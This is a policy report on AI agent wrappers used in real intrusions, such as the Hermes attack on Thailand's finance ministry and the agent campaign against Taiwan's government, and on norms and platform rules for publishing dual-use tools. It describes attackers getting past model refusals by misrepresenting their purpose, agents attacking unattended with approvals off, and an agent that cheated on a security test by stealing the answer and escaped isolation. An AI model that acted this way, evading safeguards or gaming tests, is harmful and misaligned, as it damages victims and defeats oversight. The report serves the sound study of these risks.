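Players gain access to games that their publishers may have abandoned, but the publishers may see this as copying. On 15 October decomp.dev, a site where many of the hobbyists followed each other's projects, announced that it was closing and said that AI had broken the community side of the work. The hobbyists may well have used the labs' own wrappers as much as community ones, so the case is better evidence of what amateurs can do with agents than of what open wrappers add.

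### The intrusion at Thailand's finance ministry

In July 2026 Hunt.io, a company that searches the internet for attackers' servers, found one in Hong Kong whose operator had left its files open to anyone. In *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko (2026) describe 585 files the company collected between 9 and 13 July, while the intrusion into the ministry was still going on. The files included malware, stolen passwords, scripts written for the ministry's systems, and logs from the Hermes agent.

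The operator had put Hermes in YOLO mode. The logs record the agent surveying machines on the ministry's network, looking for ways to gain more control over them, and searching a folder of office documents and personnel records going back to 2012. The operator had got into several of the ministry's systems. Hunt.io found no evidence that any data had left the network.

Hunt.io judged that Hermes "largely" drove the attack, which may slightly overstate its role. The agent's five log files cover only surveying and searching. Nobody knows how the operator first got into the network, or whether Hermes played any part in that. The server also held a custom-built backdoor, Hades, and scripts that reflected detailed knowledge of the ministry's internal network. Both show careful preparation, which Hunt.io itself credits to the operator. The attack code on the server targeted flaws that were already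 public, some of them years old.

Hunt.io has low-to-medium confidence that the operator speaks Chinese or knows the language very well. It bases this on Chinese-language traces in the files, the location of the servers and the kinds of malware the main server had hosted. It does not name a group or a government.

The Thai authorities acknowledged Hunt.io's warning on 15 July, the day they received it. The finance ministry has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*, though Thai officials later announced stronger defences against attacks that use AI agents. ThaiCERT, the national computer emergency team, describes attacks with Hermes as fast, continuous and less dependent on human commands, according to an alert from Thailand's securities regulator, the SEC.

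### The intrusions into Taiwanese government systems

On 12 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that hackers had used AI agents against Taiwan's government, citing research by Dream, an Israeli security company. Dream published its own account the same day without naming Taiwan. On 13 August Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that its monitoring units had detected AI-assisted attacks on government agencies in July.

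Dream had found an archive of 1,395 files containing the attackers' working records. The fullest summary of its findings is SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). Over about four days in early July, the attackers' system ran 12 waves of attacks. It mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employees' accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, along with passwords for internal databases. It then turned to the nuclear safety agency, the government's technology suppliers and at least seven energy companies. Some news reports describe these as further victims, but CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream as saying that the system was scanning them for weaknesses, which does not mean it broke in.

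The attackers built their system on Hermes and OpenClaw. It ran up to eight subagents at once, according to a figure from Dream that Collin Hogue-Spears, a security expert at the company Black Duck, cites in TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*. A subagent is a separate session with a model, to which the wrapper gives one part of the job, so a single model could have run all eight. The article's opening mistakenly reports eight AI models, but Tom's Hardware (2026), a computing news site, also counts agents. Dream labelled the subagents with letters from A to Q, as Exploring ChatGPT (2026) notes in *Eight AI Agents Grind Through Government Firewalls*, which implies 17 roles over the whole campaign.

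Accounts differ on how much the agents did on their own. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes it was the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government, according to Egypt Independent's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a CNN story. Dream called the attack near-autonomous, while the ministry called it a hybrid of manual work and AI agents. In AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep points out that a capable person must have chosen the target and set the objective.

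These descriptions differ less than they seem to, and the ministry's word, "hybrid", probably fits best. People picked the targets, built the system and got past the models' refusals by misrepresenting what the work was for. Once the system was running, the agents seem to have chosen many of the individual steps themselves.

The evidence for the details is weaker than the number of news stories suggests, because nearly all the figures come from Dream, which declined to share its data with Reuters. Dream reconstructed the campaign from the attackers' files, so some of the detail is the system's own record of its performance. The ministry's statement independently supports the main facts, that the attacks happened in July, came from overseas and involved agents such as OpenClaw. The ministry also said that the affected agencies had dealt with the intrusion.

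Neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed where the attackers came from. The main clue is that their internal notes were in simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China. Other files were in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, and Dream took the switching between the two as a sign of a Chinese-speaking operator. Hogue-Spears objects that only the notes are evidence about the attacker, because stolen Taiwanese files would be in traditional characters whoever took them. He still thinks the notes and the choice of targets fit an operator from the mainland. That seems reasonable, but people also write simplified Chinese in Singapore and Malaysia, and an attacker can plant misleading notes. None of this evidence links the attack to the Chinese government, although several headlines came close to making that link.

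### Speed, persistence and coordination, or new ability

In both cases the agents mostly did what skilled attackers already knew how to do. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told SecureWorld that the agents in Taiwan relied on known weaknesses, such as weak passwords and badly configured systems, rather than novel attacks. The attackers' system did look for previously unknown flaws, but according to Hogue-Spears, it searched only public sample code, and nothing it found led to a confirmed break-in on the live systems.

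Hogue-Spears notes that ordinary scanning software has tested thousands of possible entry points at machine speed for 20 years. Such software produces a list of possible weaknesses, and a person then has to decide what to do with it. The agents in Taiwan differed because they connected one finding to the next. When they obtained an account, they checked what else it opened, and if an approach failed, they looked online for another and tried again.

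Much of that follow-through comes from the wrapper, which keeps the results of one wave for the next, divides the work among subagents and has one agent check another's findings. SecureWorld reports that the system ranked lines of attack by how likely they were to succeed and discarded seven of its own false alarms, including a supposed flaw that was really a slow email server. The logs from the Thailand case support a more modest claim, that Hermes took over the tedious job of surveying a network and could do it unattended with the approval prompts off.

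So the wrappers added persistence and coordination to existing methods, which made the attacks faster. Focus Taiwan reports in *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* that the ministry similarly said agents make attacks faster, cheaper and easier to scale up.

Security experts disagree about whether this lets less skilled people mount serious attacks. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust told SecureWorld that attackers no longer need highly skilled operators to get into an organisation. Dream's account suggests otherwise. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, Dream said that a system working at this level takes more than running a model, and that the attackers, who used two free wrappers, had to tune how the agents made decisions and worked together.

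In February 2026, Amazon's cloud division described an apparently low-skilled, Russian-speaking attacker who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. When the attacker met a well-defended system, they moved on to an easier one. Amazon concluded, in remarks reprinted by Krebs on Security, that AI had given the attacker efficiency and scale rather than deeper technical skill. That distinction may not matter much for a novice, though, because someone who could not have broken into any of those devices alone has gained a new ability, even if every method was old.

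Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes another campaign that used Hermes. A Chinese-speaking attacker connected Hermes to a DeepSeek model and sent it orders through Telegram. The agent found targets, gathered attack tools and launched attacks by itself, but the confirmed results came from the attacker's manual work, and the campaign had limited impact. The attacker had also set up several other models, including Qwen, and seemed to be trying out different ones. This is a small example of how little an attacker using an open wrapper depends on any one model's developer.

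We can't tell from these reports how much the wrapper contributed and how much the model did, because nobody has run the same attack with the same model in a bare loop. The evidence from cochise suggests that better models account for much of the recent improvement in automated hacking. Without Hermes and OpenClaw, the attackers could have written a basic wrapper in a few hundred lines of code, and people capable of building the system used in Taiwan could surely have managed that. The open projects probably saved them some weeks of engineering on memory, scheduling and subagents. Without that saving, a less skilled attacker might not have carried out the attack at all.

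The weaknesses used were familiar, and as Kelley says, defenders can find and fix such problems before an agent gets to them. Trey Ford of Bugcrowd is less hopeful. He thinks the cost of a capable attack has collapsed while the cost of defence has stayed the same. Kelley and Ford, like most of the experts reporters quoted on Taiwan, work for companies that sell security products or services, which gives them some reason to present the threat as urgent.

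### How common such attacks are

These incidents show that attackers use community wrappers against governments, but they give almost no indication of how often, because security companies discovered them through data the attackers had left exposed. Hunt.io found the Thai operation on an unprotected server, and Dream found the attackers' archive online. Trend Micro, another security company, learned of a campaign against six government bodies in Mexico after a misconfigured server exposed the attackers' conversations with an AI agent. Companies would not discover attackers this way if they protected their files properly, and those attackers may well be the more skilled ones.

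Victims are not a reliable source either. Hogue-Spears says that in ordinary logs the Taiwanese attack would look like a security scan, so an organisation might notice an intrusion without realising that agents had carried it out. Some victims that do realise this will say nothing in public, as Thailand's finance ministry has done. And if the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the model's developer can't detect the abuse and report it.

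Larger published figures measure other things. Hunt.io searched its data for Hermes control pages exposed to the internet and found about 5,900 records from the previous month. Many of these pages presumably belong to ordinary users who set up the software carelessly, as O'Reilly found with OpenClaw. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025. A count that high must consist overwhelmingly of failed automated attempts, and a four-day campaign by a team of agents could add one to it or many thousands, depending on the counting rule.

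The reports also don't show what share of open wrappers' use is malicious, which would help in estimating how risky they are. No one can observe most of their use. The number of published cases will probably rise even if the number of attacks doesn't, because security companies now know what traces these agents leave and have a commercial reason to look for them. Ford told SecureWorld that the Taiwan attack was not the first AI-driven attack on a government, only the first that people had heard about. He is quite likely right, but nobody has the data to say how many came before it.

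## Norms for publishing dual-use tools

Whoever writes a wrapper decides whether to publish it, often with no outside rule to follow. Other communities have faced similar decisions about dual-use work, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Computer security researchers have argued since the 1990s about what to publish and when, and amateur biologists drew up codes of ethics in 2011. Both groups showed some restraint, but under conditions that wrapper developers mostly lack.

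### Full and coordinated disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw in a program has to decide whom to tell. Full disclosure means publishing the details, which warns users and pressures the vendor but also informs attackers. Coordinated disclosure, often called responsible disclosure, means telling the vendor privately, allowing time for a patch, and then publishing. Happe and colleagues report that practitioners argued for full disclosure, while vendors and computer emergency response teams (CERTs) preferred coordination.

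A vendor that expects no publicity may leave its customers exposed for years, but if someone publishes a flaw too early, users learn of a danger they can't yet fix. A publication deadline partly addresses both concerns, but only if there is a vendor to notify. It gives the vendor time to write a patch and limits how long the vendor can delay.

### Metasploit and the case for open attack tools

A published tool is harder to deal with than a published flaw, because no single patch makes the tool useless. The best-known example is Metasploit, a framework that the security researcher HD Moore released in 2003. It collects exploits, which are programs that each take advantage of a particular flaw. A user can choose an exploit, enter a target and run the attack without writing any code.

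Paul Litvak, then at the Israeli security company Intezer, summarised the dispute over such tools in *VB2020* (2020). Critics, who mostly work in defence, say free tools arm attackers and save them from having to develop their own. Supporters say the tools teach defenders what to expect, keep penetration testers up to date and bring new people into an understaffed industry. Litvak found very little evidence for either view, so he tried to measure how much attackers used the tools.

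He compiled open-source projects into characteristic patterns of machine code and searched for those patterns in malware. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), he checked 80 projects against thousands of samples that security companies had attributed to particular groups, and added 29 script-based tools from published reports. The most reused projects were libraries for hiding code in a computer's memory and tools for controlling a computer remotely.

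Attackers at every level of skill used published dual-use tools. The least skilled pasted in code they barely understood and forgot to remove telltale text. More capable criminals adapted the tools, and the most sophisticated groups, many of them state-backed, built them into their own toolkits. For two years, the espionage group Turla had used Metasploit to gain initial access to networks. If an attempt failed, defenders found only traces of a program that anyone could have run.

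Other counts also suggest that misuse is routine. In 2020 Recorded Future, a company that tracks attackers, found unaltered copies of the attack tool Cobalt Strike on 13.5% of the control servers it identified. Elastic, which sells security software, reported in 2024 that attack tools, including Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, accounted for about 54% of the malware alerts it observed. These figures may overstate the problem, because security products detect well-known tools most easily and an authorised test can set off the same alert. Cobalt Strike accounted for half of Elastic's attack-tool alerts even though it is a commercial product, so selling it rather than giving it away did not keep it from attackers.

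None of these counts shows what attackers would have done without the tools. Litvak thinks criminal groups use them to save resources, which suggests that those groups would need more resources without them. But reuse also makes attackers easier to catch. By searching for one of the open libraries, Intezer found malware from the Lazarus group that security products had almost entirely missed. However, Trend Micro's *From Defense to Offense* describes how attackers repackage well-known projects to avoid detection or use them as a starting point for their own.

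Litvak remained unsure whether open tools help or harm overall. He had the most doubts about complete kits, which give an intruder everything needed for the next break-in. An agent wrapper is closer to such a kit than to a library that performs a single technique.

### The amateur biologists' codes

Do-it-yourself biology, or DIYbio, is a loose movement of people who practise biotechnology outside universities and companies, many of them in shared community labs. In May 2011, delegates from five European countries met at the London School of Economics to draft a code of ethics. North American groups held a second meeting in San Francisco that July, according to the network's site, DIYbio.

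The North American draft has seven short principles, among them openness, safe practices and using biotechnology only for peaceful purposes. The European draft has ten, including a promise to remain accountable for one's actions. Neither provides for inspections or penalties. DIYbio's *Code of Ethics* notes that nobody has formally revised either draft since 2011.

Codes without penalties can still have a purpose. A report for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2013) describes codes of conduct as ways to influence behaviour and to form a group's moral identity. The DIYbio codes were better suited to the second aim, but even that aim met resistance. Notes on the website diyhpl.us (2011) record an objection that closed meetings could not represent a movement that existed mainly online, and a warning that the movement would split if the code became mandatory.

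Community labs had more practical checks. At Genspace in Brooklyn, the directors assessed each new member and project for safety and consulted outside experts when they were unsure. In most labs, the directors also approved the materials people bought, brought in or took away. The FBI chose to get to know these labs. At conferences in 2011 and 2012, its agents and leading amateurs explained their work and concerns to each other. Lab members came away with someone to call about suspicious activity, and the agents learned enough to recognise a false alarm.

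*Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013), published by the Wilson Center, reports a survey of 359 amateur biologists. Of these, 92% worked at least partly in group spaces, where others could see what they were doing, and nearly three-quarters favoured openness about their work. A quarter thought the government should oversee the field more closely right away, and 43% thought it should in future, so the community was less hostile to regulation than outsiders assumed.

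The survey probably makes the movement look better than it is. Vice's *For the most part DIY biologists are not working on creating pandemics* points out that Grushkin founded Genspace and that the respondents came from community message boards. Anyone with something to hide was unlikely to answer. The Wilson Center had also helped organise the meetings that produced the codes.

The community also did little dangerous work for its norms to restrain. Only 13% of survey respondents had synthesised a gene in the previous two years, and about 6% had worked with material that needed more than the most basic precautions. Making a new pathogen would have required an experienced virologist's skills and a supply of pathogens, and companies that make DNA to order were screening for dangerous sequences. It is therefore hard to know how much the norms contributed to the community's good record.

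### Cases the codes did not reach

About 8% of respondents worked only at home, where no lab director or fellow member could check on them. Many discussed their projects online, but Grushkin and colleagues acknowledged that they would be harder to reach.

Working openly did not guarantee restraint. In 2013 a Californian team raised almost $500,000 to develop a glowing plant and offered seeds to more than 6,000 backers. Because the team planned to insert the new genes with a gene gun, a device that fires DNA into cells, the seeds fell outside US regulation and people could plant them anywhere in the country. Both codes call for safe practices, and the North American one adds respect for the environment, but neither addresses whether mailing engineered seeds to thousands of strangers is acceptable. The team included two scientists with doctorates and announced its plans publicly, so neither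 secrecy nor ignorance explains the decision to offer the seeds.

The codes are equally vague about experiments on one's own body. *The Challenge of CRISPR-Cas Toward Bioethics* describes biohackers who pursue treatments and physical enhancements at home without medical supervision. They could accept every principle in the North American code and continue these experiments.

Stricter rules might have lost the cooperation the community offered. *Report on Governing Amateur Biology and Codes of Ethics* (Bobe, 2013) quotes the researcher Catherine Jefferson's warning that undue limits could drive an open community underground. An FBI agent with a friendly contact in a lab may learn more than an inspector whom everyone avoids, though this approach requires a lab to visit.

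### What changes when an agent does the attacking

People in both communities shared an identity, had a reputation to protect, and usually had someone to notify. Many had learned their field's ethics along with its techniques, and it took years to become dangerous. Happe and colleagues give reasons to doubt that these conditions carry over to agents built for attack.

They argue that an agent is open-ended in its behaviour, its impact and its users. Its behaviour varies because the model can act differently between runs, and a user can replace the model. Its impact has no fixed bounds because its instructions describe a general goal instead of an exploit for one target. Its users can include people who could not have written or operated an older attack tool.

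Older tools were usually open-ended in only one of these ways. A fuzzer, which feeds odd inputs to a program to make it fail, may turn up almost anything, but its output is a list of findings. A network scanner might disrupt a power plant's equipment, but few people have the access to run one there. Metasploit gave many people access to exploits, but each exploit had a known effect and the operator chose the target. Each tool's other limits made up for the one it lacked, but Happe and colleagues contend that agents remove all of these limits at once.

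The argument is persuasive for a wrapper with broad tools and a replaceable model. It is weaker for one that can only reach a practice network, because a sandbox enforced outside the model still limits the damage. But anyone with the code can remove the sandbox. Happe and colleagues also point out that human approval prevents accidents but not crimes, since a malicious user will approve the attack.

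Someone who writes an exploit for one product can notify its vendor and wait for the patch before publishing. A general agent has no single vendor to warn, because it can attack products that its developer has never heard of. When an agent finds an individual flaw, Happe and colleagues say its operators should report it to the affected vendor in the usual way.

Whoever publishes a wrapper could also warn the model's developer, at least when the wrapper depends on getting around the model's refusals. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), an audit by Happe and Cito that they have since updated, examined 54 papers presenting agents for autonomous attack. Nine of the papers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the nine reported telling the developer. Such a warning would be useful mainly for hosted models, which the developer can still update.

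Governments may fill part of the gap. In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate the handling of vulnerabilities, according to a release listed in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). A central office can pass on news of a specific flaw, but it can't arrange a patch for a general ability to find flaws.

Even the ordinary practice of notifying maintainers about flaws is under strain. In early 2026, the maintainers of cURL, a networking tool used on billions of devices, stopped paying for reports of flaws. The share of valid reports had fallen from a long-run 15% to 5% in 2025 as people sent in plausible but baseless reports written by AI. The reports have since become much better, so the maintainers now spend hours a day on good ones. Mozilla made 423 security fixes to its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. Coordinated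 disclosure only works if someone has time to read the warning and write the patch, and small volunteer projects may not have anyone who does.

Academic security researchers still have known identities and reputations, which their conferences have started to use to enforce ethical norms. Six leading conferences set ethics requirements for 2026 and reserved the right to reject papers that did not comply. USENIX Security, for example, requires authors to analyse who their work might help or harm and to list either their mitigations or the risks they leave unmitigated.

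The audit by Happe and Cito shows how much these rules would have to change. Most of the papers came out before the rules took effect.

| What the paper reported | Share of 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Measures to protect the experiment or its immediate target | 91% |
| The possibility of misuse | 57% |
| A concrete measure to reduce misuse | 15% |
| Code released | 39% |
| No code released, but attack prompts printed | 11% |
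| Code withheld or access restricted for security reasons | 7% |

The remaining 43% did not say whether their code was available. The audit counts only what authors reported, so some may have taken precautions that it missed. Still, researchers evidently thought much harder about protecting their own labs than about how others might use the tool.

A conference can reject a paper, but it cannot stop someone from posting a preprint or a hobbyist from releasing code. Many people who write wrappers do not think of themselves as security researchers. Reputation may even encourage them to publish, since a popular project can make its author famous, as OpenClaw did for Steinberger. The people who run a wrapper can remain anonymous, and they have no colleagues working beside them who might notice misuse.

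Teachers of penetration testing have long worried about showing students how to attack. Happe and colleagues describe the usual safeguards as codes of conduct, supervision and certification. Someone who has an agent do the work skips the course and the ethics taught in it. Amateur biology partly shared this problem, and *Make your own laboratory* describes a shortage of mentors to train newcomers. But nearly half of the respondents to the Wilson Center's survey had a master's or doctoral degree, so many had already learned lab safety elsewhere. A skill file can give a wrapper's user an expert's method even if the user has no such background.

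When dangerous skills take years to learn, a community has time to notice newcomers and influence them. A wrapper user may need only an afternoon, although the attackers in Taiwan still had to do a good deal of tuning. The release of a better model can also suddenly reduce the skill needed.

Happe and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how changing the underlying model affects an author's responsibility. Suppose an author builds the best available safeguards into a penetration-testing agent to keep it from reaching systems outside the test. Later, a user switches to a stronger model, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. The author's code contributed to the harm, but it seems wrong to blame the author for failing to prevent something unforeseeable.

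That defence weakens with time. Authors may not be able to predict how a future model will escape, but after cochise's sixteenfold improvement they can hardly claim that nobody expects future models to be more capable. Only two of the 54 papers in the audit said that better models would make their tool easier to abuse. Happe and colleagues want authors to publish a safety review that states which actions the wrapper refuses, which it cannot reliably prevent and how others might modify it. Such a review would at least make authors consider future models before releasing the code.

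### Whether to publish wrappers

The debate over publishing agent wrappers began before the wrappers worked well. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who founded the research group that METR grew out of, argued that sharing knowledge of language-model agents reduces risk. He reasoned that if companies spend billions on models while almost nobody works on wrappers, someone will be able to make large gains cheaply and suddenly by improving the wrappers. Early work on wrappers would use up the easy gains while models are still weak, leaving less room for a jump later.

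Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by a day now through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, though he thought the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 0.9 days. At half a day, the trade breaks even if a later day is worth twice as much as a day now. Christiano thought it was worth at least that much, because researchers will have more capable systems to study. He was still more confident about publishing what agents could do than about deliberately improving them. He reasoned that developers already have a good sense of their models' abilities, so published results mostly inform outsiders who have to respond.

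He also thought agents were a relatively safe way to build capable AI, because they work through steps that people can read and understand. Critics replied that developers would soon train models on whole tasks, which would make the steps less readable and less informative. The critics were partly right. Labs now train models inside their own wrappers, and readable steps do not ensure that an agent will stay within the spirit of its task. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped isolation because an agent was cheating on a security test by stealing the answer.

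Other opponents fear unmonitored progress spread among many people. Because wrappers are so cheap to develop and copy, regulators will struggle to control an advance that makes existing models more dangerous. The best answer from supporters of openness is that this is a reason to publish early. If a technique is public before a model's release, the developer can test the model with it. If the technique is kept secret, attackers may still get hold of it, and the developer won't have tested for it. The opponents' best reply is that a warning only helps if someone has a workable plan for acting on it.

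Evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly favor either side. Schema's sevenfold gain on ARC-AGI-3 showed that three years of open work on wrappers had not used up the easy gains. New models seem to create more room for improvement. But publishing Schema let everyone see how far the official test had understated the model's abilities.

Researchers also disagree about how much an attack wrapper contributes. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a review of 274 papers that many attack agents get their power from the wrapper, because the underlying model often refuses the same task when asked directly. The cochise results suggest that most of the recent gain came from better models. Both can be true, since a wrapper may get a model to cooperate without making it much more skilled. In that case, withholding a simple wrapper would do little to limit the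 next model's abilities, but publishing a reliable way around refusals could still do harm.

Norms about attack tools also don't cover much of what attackers use. The intruders in Taiwan relied on two general assistants, Hermes and OpenClaw. Their developers had no exploit to withhold, and keeping the projects private would have deprived a very large number of ordinary users of these assistants.

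Researchers who built explicitly offensive systems in 2026 chose different compromises. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) released its framework for coordinated attacks and withheld only the text of responses confirmed as harmful. It argues that restricting access would make independent testers rely on the institutions whose claims they want to check, and would hurt poorly funded defenders more than well-resourced attackers. The paper also acknowledges that the typical attacker still lacks expertise, which is awkward for its argument because a ready-made framework would help those attackers most.

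*MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for finding flaws in mobile apps, combined open release of the general tool with coordinated disclosure of the flaws. Its researchers found 23 previously unknown flaws and reported each one to the app's maintainers. They released the wrapper, 13 test environments and 495 automated checks, but withheld the agents' exploits and logs. They will add the remaining vulnerable examples as the fixes ship. This approach protects the 13 tested apps better than other apps the wrapper might be used against.

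*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) was the most cautious of the three projects. It demonstrated a worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, that used an AI agent to work out each attack as it went. The researchers sought guidance from their university and, because there was no vendor to notify, told several Canadian government bodies before publishing. They restricted the worm's code and experimental data to the team but planned to release the test environment so that others could study the threat.

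Withholding code may delay attackers less than it used to. Security Today's *AI is Supercharging Old-School Cybercriminal Tactics* (2025) reports that Elastic saw a 15.5% annual rise in generic threats, typically small malware-loading programs that attackers have built with AI. Happe and colleagues add that language models can turn a finished program back into source code, so releasing a tool without its code may not keep the code secret. Researchers can hardly announce a new kind of attack without describing it, and a published description of a wrapper may soon be enough for a capable coding agent to rebuild it.

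## Rules set by hosting platforms

Hosting platforms can set rules for everyone who publishes on them, whereas a researcher who withholds a tool restricts only themselves. Much of what communities build reaches users through a few such platforms. GitHub hosts code, Hugging Face and Civitai host models and add-ons, and ClawHub lists skills for OpenClaw. These platforms can change their rules in a day without waiting for legislation, but they can't control copies hosted elsewhere.

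### What a platform can do

A project may reach its users through one company that hosts its files, another that lists them on a search page and a third that handles any payments. The host can delete the files, put them behind a login, attach a warning or scan them for malicious code. The search company can lower the project's ranking or remove it from the results. A payment company can pressure the host to delete the files by threatening the host's income.

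How much this matters depends on the user. Casual users try whatever comes up first, while determined ones will spend an evening looking.

| Action | Effect on a casual user | Effect on a determined user |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the files | Often gives up | Has to find a copy |
| Requiring a login | Has to open an account | Opens one under a false name |
| Attaching a warning | May reconsider | None |
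| Scanning for malicious code | Avoids some dangerous downloads | None, if the tool does what they want |
| Hiding a project from search | May never learn that it exists | Needs a link from a forum |
| Cutting off payments | May lose a convenient service | Little, if the files are free |

Determined users lose little when a platform removes a file, because files are easy to copy. The main obstacle for casual users is not knowing which file to look for or how to run it. Some sites remove that obstacle by running the model themselves in an app, so a visitor only has to upload a picture or type a request. Deleting such an app affects casual users most, since without it they would need suitable hardware and some technical skill.

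### GitHub's rules on exploit code

In March 2021 the security researcher Nguyen Jang posted code on GitHub demonstrating how to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, soon removed the code and told Jang that it broke the site's acceptable use policies. According to a post on the BreachExchange mailing list, GitHub wanted to protect Exchange servers because attackers were already exploiting the flaw. Vumetric's *GitHub's new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks* (2021) describes an immediate backlash from security researchers, who felt that GitHub was policing legitimate research because it affected a Microsoft product.

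GitHub invited comments on its rules in April 2021 and announced a new version on 4 June in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). It explicitly permitted dual-use security tools and said it would assume that people post them with good intentions. It prohibited using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, which it defined as overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. It also explained how authors could appeal.

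If attackers abuse a dual-use project very widely, GitHub may restrict the copy they are using, usually by requiring a login and only as a last resort by deleting it. It keeps restrictions temporary where it can and does not try to permanently remove the content or other copies from the site. It recommends, but does not require, that authors label harmful material and give a contact for complaints.

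It is unclear whether these rules would have let GitHub remove Jang's code. Attackers were exploiting the flaw, but the rules concern attacks that use GitHub to deliver the code. The accounts of the case don't mention anyone using his copy, and they give no evidence that removing it slowed the attacks. The main lasting result was clearer permission for researchers to publish.

GitHub has been stricter about tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, an app that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes, though the Daily Dot reported that such apps kept spreading elsewhere. In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), GitHub proposed banning projects designed or promoted for making such images or disinformation. It compared the ban to its rules on exploits, because software with legitimate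 uses would still be allowed. In GitHub's public discussion of the proposal, one developer asked whether kitchen knives should be banned too, and who would judge which tools qualified.

An attack tool can therefore stay on GitHub unless people abuse it on a large scale, but under the 2024 proposal an image tool could be removed for its purpose alone. A tool's purpose is hard to tell from its code, so reviewers would have to rely largely on the author's description, which the author can easily rewrite.

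### Face-swapping and image-model add-ons

Image generation is the closest precedent for agent wrappers, because hobbyists were extending models that others had released. The first big dispute was about face-swapping. By early 2018, people on the Reddit forum r/deepfakes were using community-made software to put the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. Reddit banned the forum on 7 February (Vice, *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit*, 2018). A dedicated site, MrDeepfakes, opened a week later (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, 2026). It lasted seven years and became one of the largest places to share such material.

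Members of other Reddit forums prepared to move before Reddit acted. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) describes how moderators of r/The_Donald, a political forum, set up a backup site in 2019 and advertised it at the top of the forum. Reddit restricted the forum in February 2020.

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, opened in November 2022. Many of its files are LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that let an image model reproduce a particular face, character or style. Making a LoRA is fine-tuning rather than wrapping, but both are cheap ways to extend a model that someone else trained.

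*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 add-ons tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women. Some of the people depicted were not public figures in any ordinary sense, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Someone with a good home computer could make such an add-on in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photos.

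These counts don't show how many images people made or how many were sexual. About 15% of the add-ons had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had explicit tags. But uploaders had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai's rules prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on the site. The rules didn't clearly prohibit models that could produce such pictures, so a model could stay up as long as its sample pictures were innocent. Civitai also encouraged people to make these add-ons by letting users tip the makers and, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), by ranking makers of models of celebrities on a leaderboard.

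Payment companies pushed Civitai to tighten its content rules. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people earning money from depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost card payments from 23 May, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site would remove every model and image of a real person, even innocent ones, because specialist payment companies required this before they would continue talks. Tensor.Art, a similar site, announced "temporary" restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

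Civitai's users had begun organising on Discord earlier in May to save the models, and Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

### Whether removal reduced use or moved it

Many image models remained available after their original hosts removed them. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sites for image models that their makers advertised for purposes at least one major site restricts, including sexual content and copyright infringement. They found 23,947, counting copies separately, of which 8,318 were on CivArchive, an index of models from other sites. Civitai had removed 997 of those 8,318, about 12%, but they were still available through CivArchive. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined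 pornographic models that 4chan users shared through an archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63% of them at least once, but all the deleted ones could still be downloaded.

The survival of copies doesn't show that as many people still use the models. CivArchive collects models from other sites, so the burst of new listings there on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, shows that someone kept copies rather than that users moved, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a mass migration. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely changed, falling from 451 in April to 446 in May. The 5,000 models that users moved to Hugging Face are only about a seventh of the celebrity add-ons that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, though other archives may hold many more.

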